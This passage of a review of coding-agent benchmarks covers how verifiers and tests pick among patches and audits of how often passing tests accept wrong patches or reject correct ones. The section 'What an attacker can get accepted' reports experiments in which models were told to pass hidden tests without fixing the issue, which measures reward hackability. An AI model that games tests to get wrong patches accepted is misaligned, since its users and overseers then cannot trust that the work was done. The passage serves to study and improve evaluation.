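More than half of the improvement over the verifier comes from the regression tests, which the project's developers had already written. The generated tests add 3.6 points. Cutting the pool to n candidates adds only 1.2 points, or six tasks, which could be chance. Jain and colleagues think the cut helps by removing poor patches before a toxic test can push them to the top.

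They also found that extra tests can be a better use of computing power than extra patches. With 16 candidates, the hybrid reached 47.6%. Adding five more candidates raised this to 48.4%, while running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. These runs usually take much less computing power than writing more patches.

In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) later ran the same kind of hybrid on new patches from the R2E-Gym model. With 16 candidates, it reached 46.6%, lower than the 49.4% Jain and colleagues reported with the same number of candidates. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues used only one set of generated tests per task. Replacing R2E-Gym's verifier with one from a newer project, DeepSWE, raised the result to 49.7%. On patches from DeepSWE's own model, four verifiers gave results between 58.0% and 59.8%. The choice of verifier therefore seems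 to matter only moderately once the system also uses tests.

Other combinations have given similar results. The Scale AI team found that rubrics and generated tests together can select better than either alone. In *Satori-SWE*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025) used both a learned reward model and tests to choose among 50 patches, having noticed that the reward model could become unreliable as the number of candidates grew, while tests did poorly with only a few. The combination reached 41.6%, compared with 35.8% for a single attempt. Some of this gain may come from the model having written some of the patches by revising its earlier ones.

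Zeng and colleagues also combined rewards in training. They took a model that resolved 137 of the 500 tasks when given the right files to edit, and trained it with three different rewards:

| Reward | Tasks resolved | Patches with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 137 | 427 |
| Text similarity to the reference patch | 141 | 478 |
| Learned reward model | 171 | 404 |

With both rewards, the model resolved 179 tasks. Most of the combination's benefit came from the reward model, which helped it fix issues but led to more syntax errors. Text similarity helped it write valid code but hardly helped it fix issues.

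Even good scorers miss a large part of the possible gain. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, applied open-source verifiers to patches from a 32-billion-parameter model that resolved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Choosing among up to 32 attempts added 4.5%. The gap between the selected patches and Pass@K, the share of tasks that at least one of K attempts resolves, reached 15% with 16 attempts and continued to grow with more attempts.

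Selection also affects how to read the scores of commercial models. Jain and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3% and, separately, at 70.3% under the label "Best@Any". The label suggests several attempts at each task but doesn't specify how one was chosen. Such a score can't be compared with one from a single attempt or used to judge how well any particular scorer works.

### The cost of choosing

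In the Scale AI experiment, scoring 16 patches for one task cost an average of $0.29 with rubrics, $0.52 with generated tests and $0.74 with similarity to a model-written patch. Most of this paid for Sonnet to write the rubric, tests or patch, which happens once per task. Grading each extra patch against a rubric cost $0.003, so rubrics remain cheap for large pools.

Tests can also be slow. Generating ten patches and choosing one took Zeng and colleagues 18.1 seconds per task with their reward model and 92.8 seconds with tests.

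A verifier that reads full work records can use more tokens than writing the patches does. Han and colleagues found that the DeepSWE model used about 850,000 tokens per task to generate 16 candidates, and a hybrid verifier used about 1,050,000 to choose among them. The learned part of the verifier used most of those tokens because it has to read all 16 records in full.

They avoid most of this reading by using the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each token as it writes. Their filter, LatentSift, works as follows:

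1. Save hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at training tasks.
2. At each step of a new attempt, average the states separately for the model's reasoning, its actions and the output it receives.
3. For each of the three averages, find the nearest saved state from a failed attempt and the nearest from a successful one. Subtract the distance to the successful one from the distance to the failed one, so that a positive result means the step looks more like a success.
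4. Average these differences over the attempt, with more weight on later steps, and rank the candidates on each of the three results. A candidate keeps the lowest of its three ranks.
5. Average this rank with one from a small trained scorer that also reads the hidden states, and keep the top half of the candidates.

The system then runs the tests on the remaining candidates and uses the learned verifier only on those that survive, about four per task. These are the results with 16 candidates, compared with the usual hybrid:

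| Model that wrote the patches | Best@16, usual hybrid | Tokens per task | Best@16, LatentSift | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 59.3% | 1,035,000 | 60.1% | 392,000 |
| Code World Model | 54.2% | 930,000 | 54.2% | 467,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | 46.6% | 600,000 | 47.7% | 305,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 14B | 43.3% | 575,000 | 43.0% | 291,000 |

LatentSift cut the resources needed to choose a patch by about half or more, with little change in the results. The differences in Best@16 are too small to show that LatentSift selects better patches.

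The savings come mainly from calling the learned verifier on fewer candidates, and narrowing 16 candidates to eight is fairly easy. Han and colleagues looked at the tasks where at least one of DeepSWE's 16 patches was correct. Keeping eight patches at random retained a correct one on 93.2% of these tasks, since many tasks had several. The learned verifier retained one on 97.4%, and LatentSift on 97.7%. On the 32B R2E-Gym model's patches, keeping the eight attempts with the fewest steps led to a Best@16 of 47.6%, almost the same as LatentSift's 47.7%. On DeepSWE's patches, the same rule led to 58.4%, below LatentSift's 60.1%.

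LatentSift needs access to the model's hidden states, so it works only for people who run the model themselves. Someone using a commercial model through an API could still use a cheap filter based on length, or run the regression tests before paying for a verifier to read the records.

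## How often do passing tests accept a wrong patch?

Researchers measure how often the hidden tests accept a wrong patch by rechecking patches that passed. They read the patches, run them alongside the reference patch or write further tests.

These checks usually report the share of passing patches that are wrong, which depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose a benchmark's tests pass every correct patch and 15% of wrong ones. A strong model writes 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones. Six of the wrong ones pass, so 6 of the 66 passing patches, or 9%, are wrong. With the same tests, a weaker model writes 20 correct patches and 80 wrong ones. Twelve of the wrong ones pass, so 12 of the 32 passing patches, or 38%, are wrong.

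### Reading the patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that had passed the tests of the full SWE-bench. SWE-agent, an early coding agent, had written them with GPT-4. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch, then discussed their disagreements. They attributed 78 of the passes (31.1%) to weak tests. Of these patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22.3%) were incorrect or incomplete.

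Another 82 of the 251 patches solved issues whose description or comments already contained the fix. These patches may be correct, so they are evidence of easy tasks rather than weak tests. The paper's best-known result, a fall in SWE-agent's resolution rate from 12.47% to 3.97%, combines the two problems. The 12.47% also counts all 286 patches that the benchmark had marked as resolved, although according to the logs only 251 passed every test. Starting from those 251 and removing only the 78 that passed because of weak tests would lower the rate from 10.9% to 7.5%.

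Reading patches without running them can also lead to mistakes. One patch that Aleithan and colleagues call incorrect adds a way to reverse an ordered set in Django. They say the reference patch reverses the underlying dictionary while SWE-agent's patch reverses only its keys, so the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python also returns only its keys. If their description is right, the two patches give the same elements in the same order, and running both on one example would have shown this.

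### Running a patch alongside the reference patch

In a study published in March 2025, Wang and colleagues ran every passing patch from three tools on SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands.

Wang and colleagues first ran the existing project tests that SWE-bench leaves out of its grading. They ignored tests of coding style and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch to exclude unreliable ones. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, which is strong evidence of errors in those patches. For example, one CodeStory patch changed how Django encodes session data in a way that didn't work with the existing decoder.

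To look for errors that the existing tests miss, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing. It works as follows:

1. Skip the candidate if it is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. Run the project's tests under each patch and record the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably have clear expectations about what it does.
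3. Keep at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.
4. Give GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both patches and the code around the target. Ask it for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other.
5. If a test fails under both patches, let the model try to repair it, up to twice.
6. Run each remaining test 20 times under each patch. Keep it if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

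For the rate limiter, PatchDiff's model might write a test with a count of 6 and a limit of 5. The reference patch blocks that request, but candidate B (`count == limit`) lets it through.

The reference patch makes this possible by supplying the right output for each new input. New inputs are easy to generate automatically, but the right outputs are usually unknown, which testing researchers call the *oracle problem*. Xiong and colleagues had no reference patch for their 2018 filter, so they assumed that a correct patch would barely change how the program runs on tests that already passed, but would change how it runs on tests that failed. This assumption exposes a bad patch for a charting library that made the drawing function return immediately. The patch passed the library's tests because they checked only that drawing caused no error. However, a correct patch may need to change how the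 program runs on a test that already passed, so the filter could make mistakes that a comparison with the reference patch would avoid.

PatchDiff found behavioural differences in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed all the project's existing tests. The true share of patches that behave differently is probably higher, because a small model wrote the tests and PatchDiff tried no more than ten functions per patch.

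### When a difference is an error

Some differences from the reference patch don't matter. A test with a count of 4.5 would distinguish the rate limiter's candidate A (`count > limit - 1`) from the reference patch, but request counts are always whole numbers. A patch can also differ because the developers' pull request contained changes unrelated to the issue.

Wang and colleagues therefore judged a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. One author examined each patch and discussed unclear cases with another. They found 22 patches (28.6%) certainly incorrect and only 4 certainly correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the issues left the relevant details open.

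One of the undecided patches concerned matplotlib, the plotting library. Saving a figure to a file failed because the figure contained an object that Python can't save. CodeStory's patch removed that object before saving and left its place empty when the figure was loaded, which is a common way to handle the problem. With the reference patch, the object is still available after loading. The user who reported the issue didn't specify which behavior they wanted, so they might have been happy with either patch.

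The 22 incorrect patches had four kinds of error:

- Eleven fixed the issue but broke something else, like the sympy patch that stopped checking for imaginary coordinates.
- Six fixed the issue only for some inputs. One was supposed to let a scikit-learn setting take any fraction between 0 and 1, but some fractions still caused an error.
- Three made an unnecessary change that did harm. One repeated a line of code, which added items to a list twice.
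- Two contained plain coding errors in lines that the tests never ran, such as the name of an exception that didn't exist.

The tools were more likely to change too much than too little. The difference arose in 21 of the 77 cases because the candidate changed behaviour that the reference patch left alone, and in only four because the candidate omitted a change. Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 incorrect patches.

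If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are incorrect. Running the existing tests had exposed another 23 incorrect patches that PatchDiff missed. Together these make up about 11% of the 877 passing patches, and removing them would lower the tools' resolution rates by just over six percentage points on average. Another 51 patches in the sample are undecided because the issue gives no basis for judging them. If all 51 were incorrect, the same calculation would give about 31%, so the estimate depends mostly on how to treat these patches.

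### What an attacker can get accepted

These patches came from tools meant to fix the issue. In another kind of experiment, a model is instructed to pass the tests without fixing it. Training on test results rewards any patch that passes, so this experiment shows which wrong patches a model could be rewarded for if it learned to look for gaps in the tests.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) ran this experiment on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model saw the issue, the tests that had to start passing and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which it was told not to reproduce. It could propose up to three patches per task. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it with the attacker's patch and with the reference patch. A task counted as *hackable* if at least one patch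 passed the official tests but behaved differently from the reference patch.

The script also marked which inputs the issue mentions. A difference on one of those inputs is better evidence of an error than a difference on an input that the user may never have considered. These are the shares of the 49 tasks that were hackable by each standard:

| Attacking model | Difference on any input | Difference on an input in the issue |
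|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. In the three runs with the reference patch, it found a way past the tests at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks. A single percentage can't describe how hackable the official tests are, because even with the same tests, the result depends on how capable the attacker is, what it can see and how many attempts it gets.

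The attackers sometimes wrote the correct fix, though Rajan had asked them not to. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them every passing patch was effectively the reference patch. The first version of the paper didn't check for this and reported that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. For a small bug, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass. The model may also have remembered the fixes from training, since they are public.

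The 57.8% is not a rate of confirmed wrong patches. Rajan read the passing patches from Sonnet 4 and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a genuine hack, but nobody read the differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The tasks are also a poor sample of the benchmark, because they come from the start of the dataset and cover only two of its 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy. Even in a random sample, 11 hackable tasks out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%.

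Rajan also used Sonnet 5.5 to attack some newer benchmarks, under a stricter rule that counted a patch as a hack only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed. The model hacked 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the maintainers had put 404 engineer-hours into repairing that benchmark. It also hacked 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark written from scratch (not the coding model of the same name). These rates are lower bounds, because the model had only one attempt with the tests visible and one without. On another 35 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, it wrote a passing patch that the checks could neither confirm as a hack nor rule out as one.

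### What ordinary use produces

A model that is trying to fix an issue may never use the gaps an attacker finds. To see whether those gaps raise ordinary scores, Rajan looked at the results of 134 systems on the 49 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 tasks in its first run, and the systems resolved those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty.

Weak tests could explain this, but so could easier tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests by any means, including a correct fix, on 32 tasks, among them all 28 hacked ones. The systems did better on those 32 tasks by almost the same margin, 27.1 points. When all three attack runs were combined, there was still a modest link between hackable tasks and higher scores that ease of passing didn't explain. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ordinary systems benefit from hackable tests.

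Checking the patches that ordinary systems produce is more direct. A wrong patch doesn't prove that the model was trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates *unearned passes*, which an agent didn't reach by an acceptable process, from violations, which require evidence of deliberate exploitation.

Rajan checked patches that developers had used as training data. One set came from SWE-smith, a project that makes training tasks by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on 5,016 work records, keeping each record because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference patches, using one patch per task and leaving out those with the same text as the reference:

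- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the issue describes
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to Claude Opus 5.5

One of the wrong fixes removed the check that a login service was using a secure connection. Another made a library that recognises programming languages load only 400 of its 589 language definitions. Opus classified 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, including changes in the order or format of the output, and 18 as uncertain. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did. A language model had written the issues for these inserted bugs, so they didn't always match the reference patches.

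Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing Opus's verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged another 32 to be wrong. The rate is 6.4% if we count only the patches both models judged wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either did. No person labelled any of these patches. Anthropic's models wrote the test inputs and made all the judgements, so they could miss the same errors even after a second model's review.

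In a second training set, from R2E-Gym, 81 of 485 patches (16.7%) behaved differently on an input from the issue, and Opus judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong. In a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were judged wrong. Rajan used a stricter procedure for this set, so the lower rate doesn't show that NVIDIA's data is cleaner. Two models had to agree that a patch was wrong before a model reviewed it again more strictly. Eight patches that only one model had called wrong didn't get that review. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

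Two of the nine wrong patches in NVIDIA's data passed because the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could pass them. Most of the other seven fixed only part of the issue or broke something else. Wang and colleagues found similar errors in the patches they studied.

### TestJack

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate, refuting 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks.

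TestJack compares each patch with both the reference solution and the task's instructions. An agent running GPT-5.5 does the work:

1. It breaks the instructions into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests check.
2. It looks for faults in the patch, especially in code that the official tests never run.
3. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that passes on the reference solution and fails on the patch.
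4. A reviewing agent compares the test with the instructions. It rejects tests that demand something the instructions don't ask for.

Yao and colleagues count a patch as refuted if it fails at least one accepted test. Running each test on the reference solution catches many mistakes in the test. The review is meant to avoid refuting patches that differ from the reference only in ways the instructions allow. PatchDiff also needs human judgement for these patches.

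The method's most convincing example is a SWE-bench Pro task that asked for changes to Navidrome, a music server, so that it would store the locations of album images in its database. A patch from GPT-5.6 Sol found the images but never created the database column for their locations. The official test checks only that the server finds an image, so the patch passed. Some of the project's existing tests fail because of the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

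Other cases are harder because the instructions are ambiguous. One DeepSWE task asks for a flag that shows whether a text window is following its newest entries, but doesn't define the flag for when automatic scrolling is off. For an empty window with scrolling off, the flag is false in the reference solution but true in all 30 passing attempts. TestJack treats a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions don't state it and most of the models skip it, and doesn't count a patch as wrong for missing it. This rule found ambiguous requirements in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it could also excuse real errors, since models can all misread a task in the same way.

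The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSWE supplied 2,848 of the passing attempts and 1,240 of the refuted ones, a rate of 43.5%. The rate for the other four benchmarks combined was 18.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack refuted only 61 of 805 attempts, or 7.6%. That is close to the estimate of 11% by Wang and colleagues, though the models and methods differ. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because it uses tests written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. One possible reason is that its instructions contain many detailed requirements, which give a patch more ways to fail.

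### Why 43.5% and 0.9% can describe the same benchmark

Rajan also checked passing patches on DeepSWE and confirmed errors in only 0.9% of them. Yao and colleagues checked attempts by several Claude, GPT and Gemini models on version 1.0 of the benchmark. Rajan used version 1.1 and the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available, and left out tasks that had already been repaired or excluded. Stronger models and better tasks should both lower the error rate, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two audits.

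The steps in Rajan's audit suggest a better explanation. Of 1,344 passing patches:

- 542 (40.3%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement in the instructions
- 47 (3.5%) were wrong according to both of two models that screened them separately
- 12 (0.9%) were wrong according to a further, stricter review by a model

The first of these rates is close to TestJack's 43.5%, so both audits found possible problems in about two patches out of five. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because a patch can give a different answer from the reference and still do what the instructions ask. The large gap between the audits appeared only when Rajan used models to classify which differences mattered.

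TestJack's reviewer decides whether a test is fair, and any patch that fails a fair test is refuted, however minor the fault. Rajan's reviewers judge the patch itself and can dismiss a difference as harmless. This difference can matter in a DeepSWE task that asks for a new way to store cookies in httpx, a Python library for sending web requests, and requires certain cookies to be sent only over HTTPS. One patch also sent them over secure WebSocket connections, which are encrypted too. TestJack counted this as an error because the instructions allow only HTTPS, but a more lenient reviewer might call it harmless. Few reviewers would excuse the fault in nine other patches for the same task, which crashed when a program used the new store for a single request, even though the instructions say this should work.

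Requiring several reviewers to agree also lowers the number of patches counted as wrong. If three reviewers each recognise 80% of the wrong patches and err independently, all three will recognise only about 51% of them. Rajan's final review classed 20 of the 47 patches as harmless and left 15 undecided. Counting the undecided ones as wrong would raise the rate from 0.9% to 2.0%. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong.

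TestJack's results also depend on the rule for confirming errors. Yao and colleagues tried a reduced version that audits a few attempts at each task, then runs the resulting tests on all the others without reviewing each new failure. It refuted 64.0% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, compared with 43.5% for the full audit. Both versions refuted roughly 900 of the same attempts, which is 32% of those that had passed and only about half of those the reduced version refuted. SWE-ABS, which adds tests to a benchmark before any attempts are examined, rejected 8.6% of the same set of passing DeepSWE attempts.

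The patches on DeepSWE therefore often depart from the reference solution or the detailed instructions, but the audits don't show how often this would matter to a user. Experienced developers could narrow the range by judging a random sample of the patches that TestJack refutes but Rajan's procedure clears.

Each rate below is a share of patches that had already passed their tests. Rajan's attack rates are excluded because they are shares of tasks.

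| Source | Passing patches | What counted as wrong | Who or what judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, SWE-bench | Incorrect, incomplete or in a different place from the reference | Three authors, by reading | 31.1% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112, SWE-bench Verified | Incorrect or incomplete | The authors, by reading | 22.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, SWE-bench Verified | Fails an existing test that the benchmark doesn't run | The project's tests | 7.8% |
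| Wang and colleagues | 877, SWE-bench Verified | Certainly incorrect | Existing tests, and two authors on a sample of 77 | About 11% |
| Yao and colleagues | 805, SWE-bench Verified | Fails a new test of a requirement | GPT-5.5 and the reference solution | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | 751, SWE-bench Pro | Same | Same | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,848, DeepSWE 1.0 | Same | Same | 43.5% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487, all five benchmarks | Same | Same | 34.4% |
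| Rajan | 873, SWE-smith training data | Differs on an input from the issue and is a wrong fix | One Claude model | 6.9% |
| Rajan | 485, R2E-Gym training data | Same | One Claude model | 5.4% |
| Rajan | 384, Open-SWE-Traces | Same | Two Claude models and a stricter model review | 2.3% |
| Rajan | 1,344, DeepSWE 1.1 | Differs on a stated requirement and is a wrong fix | Two Claude models and a stricter model review | 0.9% |

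## When do tests reject good patches or miss what reviewers care about?

Hidden tests fail some correct patches. Developers usually write these tests to confirm their own fix, so a test can depend on a choice that another developer would have no reason to make. Tests also check only what the code does when it runs, so the project's maintainers may refuse to merge a patch that passes.

### How a correct patch fails

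Some tests require a name that the issue never mentions. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user asks for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show type hints in the diagrams it draws. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. A correct fix doesn't need a function with this name, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but a patch without one fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs. SWE-bench's filter for tests that call newly introduced functions evidently missed this task.

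The same fault can enter training data. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system that builds coding tasks automatically. In one of its examples, the tests import a function, `to_bool`, that only the reference patch introduces, so none of the 21 tests can run on a patch that lacks a function with that name.

Other tests require an exact value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date widget crashes when a request contains a very large year, month or day. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0". The widget already returns whatever the user entered for other invalid dates. A patch that does the same for very large numbers prevents the crash but fails the test. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the developers of Agentless inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench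 Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and found that 10% similarly lacked necessary information, such as a required name or string.

A test can also check unrelated work from the same pull request. In one sympy task, the reported problem is that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, misses a root at zero. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

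Tests sometimes reject good patches because of the computer that runs them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) lists nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including requests-1724, whose tests need the internet. Some of these tests send files to a public website. Models had solved all nine tasks with network access, but without it the tests time out whatever the patch contains. Faults in the grading software can also make good patches fail. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that the reference patches for 23 of 50 tasks failed in its own evaluator, partly because the evaluator misread the test output.

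Running the tests on the reference patch exposes faults in the environment, because a patch known to be correct then fails. It doesn't show when a test expects a name or value that the task description never states, because the reference patch always contains that name or value.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. At least 59.4% of the tasks had a serious fault:

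- 35.5% had tests that enforce particular implementation details
- 18.8% had tests for functionality that the issue doesn't mention
- 5.1% had other problems

OpenAI describes all of these as tasks with tests that reject correct solutions, although it doesn't explain what the other problems were.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so they are probably more common in this group than in the rest of the benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, and the full share would be higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks also have unfair tests. All 500 had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which reviewers flagged 61.1% of the original tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

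Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that would reject a reasonable fix. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each issue and its tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. For 117 tasks (23%), both models answered that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks that earlier evidence had already marked as unfair or fair, the two models together flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. However, the fair tasks were easy to recognise, because three human reviewers had found no fault in their tests and at least 90% of the top 30 systems had solved them. The models may make more mistakes on harder tasks.

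Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests, though some may still be wrong because looser tests can also accept bad patches. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed too.

OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), examined SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended in February as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, 249 (34.1%) were marked as broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken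 and has withdrawn its recommendation.

It counted four kinds of defect:

- tests that enforce details the instructions don't specify
- instructions that leave out requirements which the tests check and a developer couldn't reasonably infer
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete fixes pass
- instructions that contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour

One example of the last kind is a task from a project called OpenLibrary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The instructions give examples of text with one leading space, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

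The 30% overstates how many tasks reject good patches, because it also includes tasks whose tests check too little and so accept bad ones. The engineers named such tests as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves roughly 25% and 23%, respectively, though the engineers often found several defects in one task, so this is only an estimate. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar share when they repaired the benchmark for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, with unstated requirements or contradictions as the main defect in 156 of the 731 tasks (21%). They also changed or removed 247 tasks because of the grading setup or environment. In one, the grader skipped a test because a program called SoftHSM was missing, then counted it as a failure.

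By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain many of these passes. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the detail the test requires.

### What this does to selection and training

Suppose the rate limiter's developers had moved the comparison into a new function called `over_limit`, and their tests import it. Candidate A (`count > limit - 1`) fixes the bug in the existing function, so it fails those tests. If a scorer correctly ranks A first, the benchmark still records a mistake. If no candidate defines `over_limit`, Pass@K also falls, and the issue looks too hard for the model. A generated test with the same kind of unstated requirement does more direct harm, because it may cause the system to discard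 a working patch and submit a worse one.

The effect on training depends on whether any attempt uses the name the tests require. Suppose a model fixes the rate limiter correctly in all eight attempts, but only one uses the required name, `over_limit`. That attempt scores 1 and the others score 0. After subtracting the average of 0.125, as common training methods do, the first gets 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Training therefore makes seven correct fixes less likely because they use a different name. If no attempt uses the required name, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the issue.

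A model can also get the detail from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training data helps in this way only with old public issues, because it can't contain the fix for a new one.

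Some guesses reflect useful skill, since a good developer follows a project's conventions without being told. Aggarwal and Hu found four supposedly fair tasks whose tests require an unstated choice, such as a particular order for a list. Nearly all the top systems made the expected choice. It is reasonable to reward a system for following a clear convention, but when several names are equally natural, rewarding the expected one mostly reinforces luck or recall.

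Adding the missing details to the instructions makes the tests fairer, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* distinguishes resolving an original issue from meeting a detailed specification. A model that does well with detailed specifications may still struggle with the short, vague reports that users write.

### Qualities that tests seldom measure

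A patch for the rate limiter could pass tests of the function and still have problems with maintainability, scope or documentation. One patch could copy the corrected comparison into three files, so anyone who later changed the rule would have to find all three copies. Another could fix the line but also reformat hundreds of unrelated ones, making the change hard to review. A third could fix the code but leave a manual that still says the service blocks clients only above the limit.

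Security faults affect what the code does, but often only in situations the tests don't try. Rajan found one such fault in a patch used to train R2E-Gym's model. The patch had passed its tests, but it set a website's cookie for every subdomain even when the developer had turned off the option that allows this.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an agent can pass every test while making the codebase worse in ways a reviewer would immediately reject. They want benchmarks to assess design as well, such as whether a patch reuses existing code and follows the project's conventions. They cite a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which asked maintainers to review patches of this kind.

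### What maintainers rejected

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches across 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

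As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches that their projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. It removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches and asked the reviewers not to object to missing tests, both of which should have helped the models.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' benchmark scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when METR used the maintainers' decisions instead of the test results.

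The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting a patch included:

- it didn't resolve the issue correctly
- it broke other code
- its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards

Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because the code was functionally wrong. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

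Maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human patches, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. Adjusting for those rejections narrows the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 34.9 points to 24.2, so strict reviewing explains less than half of the original gap.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be as low as 54% or as high as 80%, which would change the adjusted score in the example from 50% to 63% or 43%, respectively. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of their projects' history. That would inflate the human acceptance rate and make the AI patches look worse by comparison.

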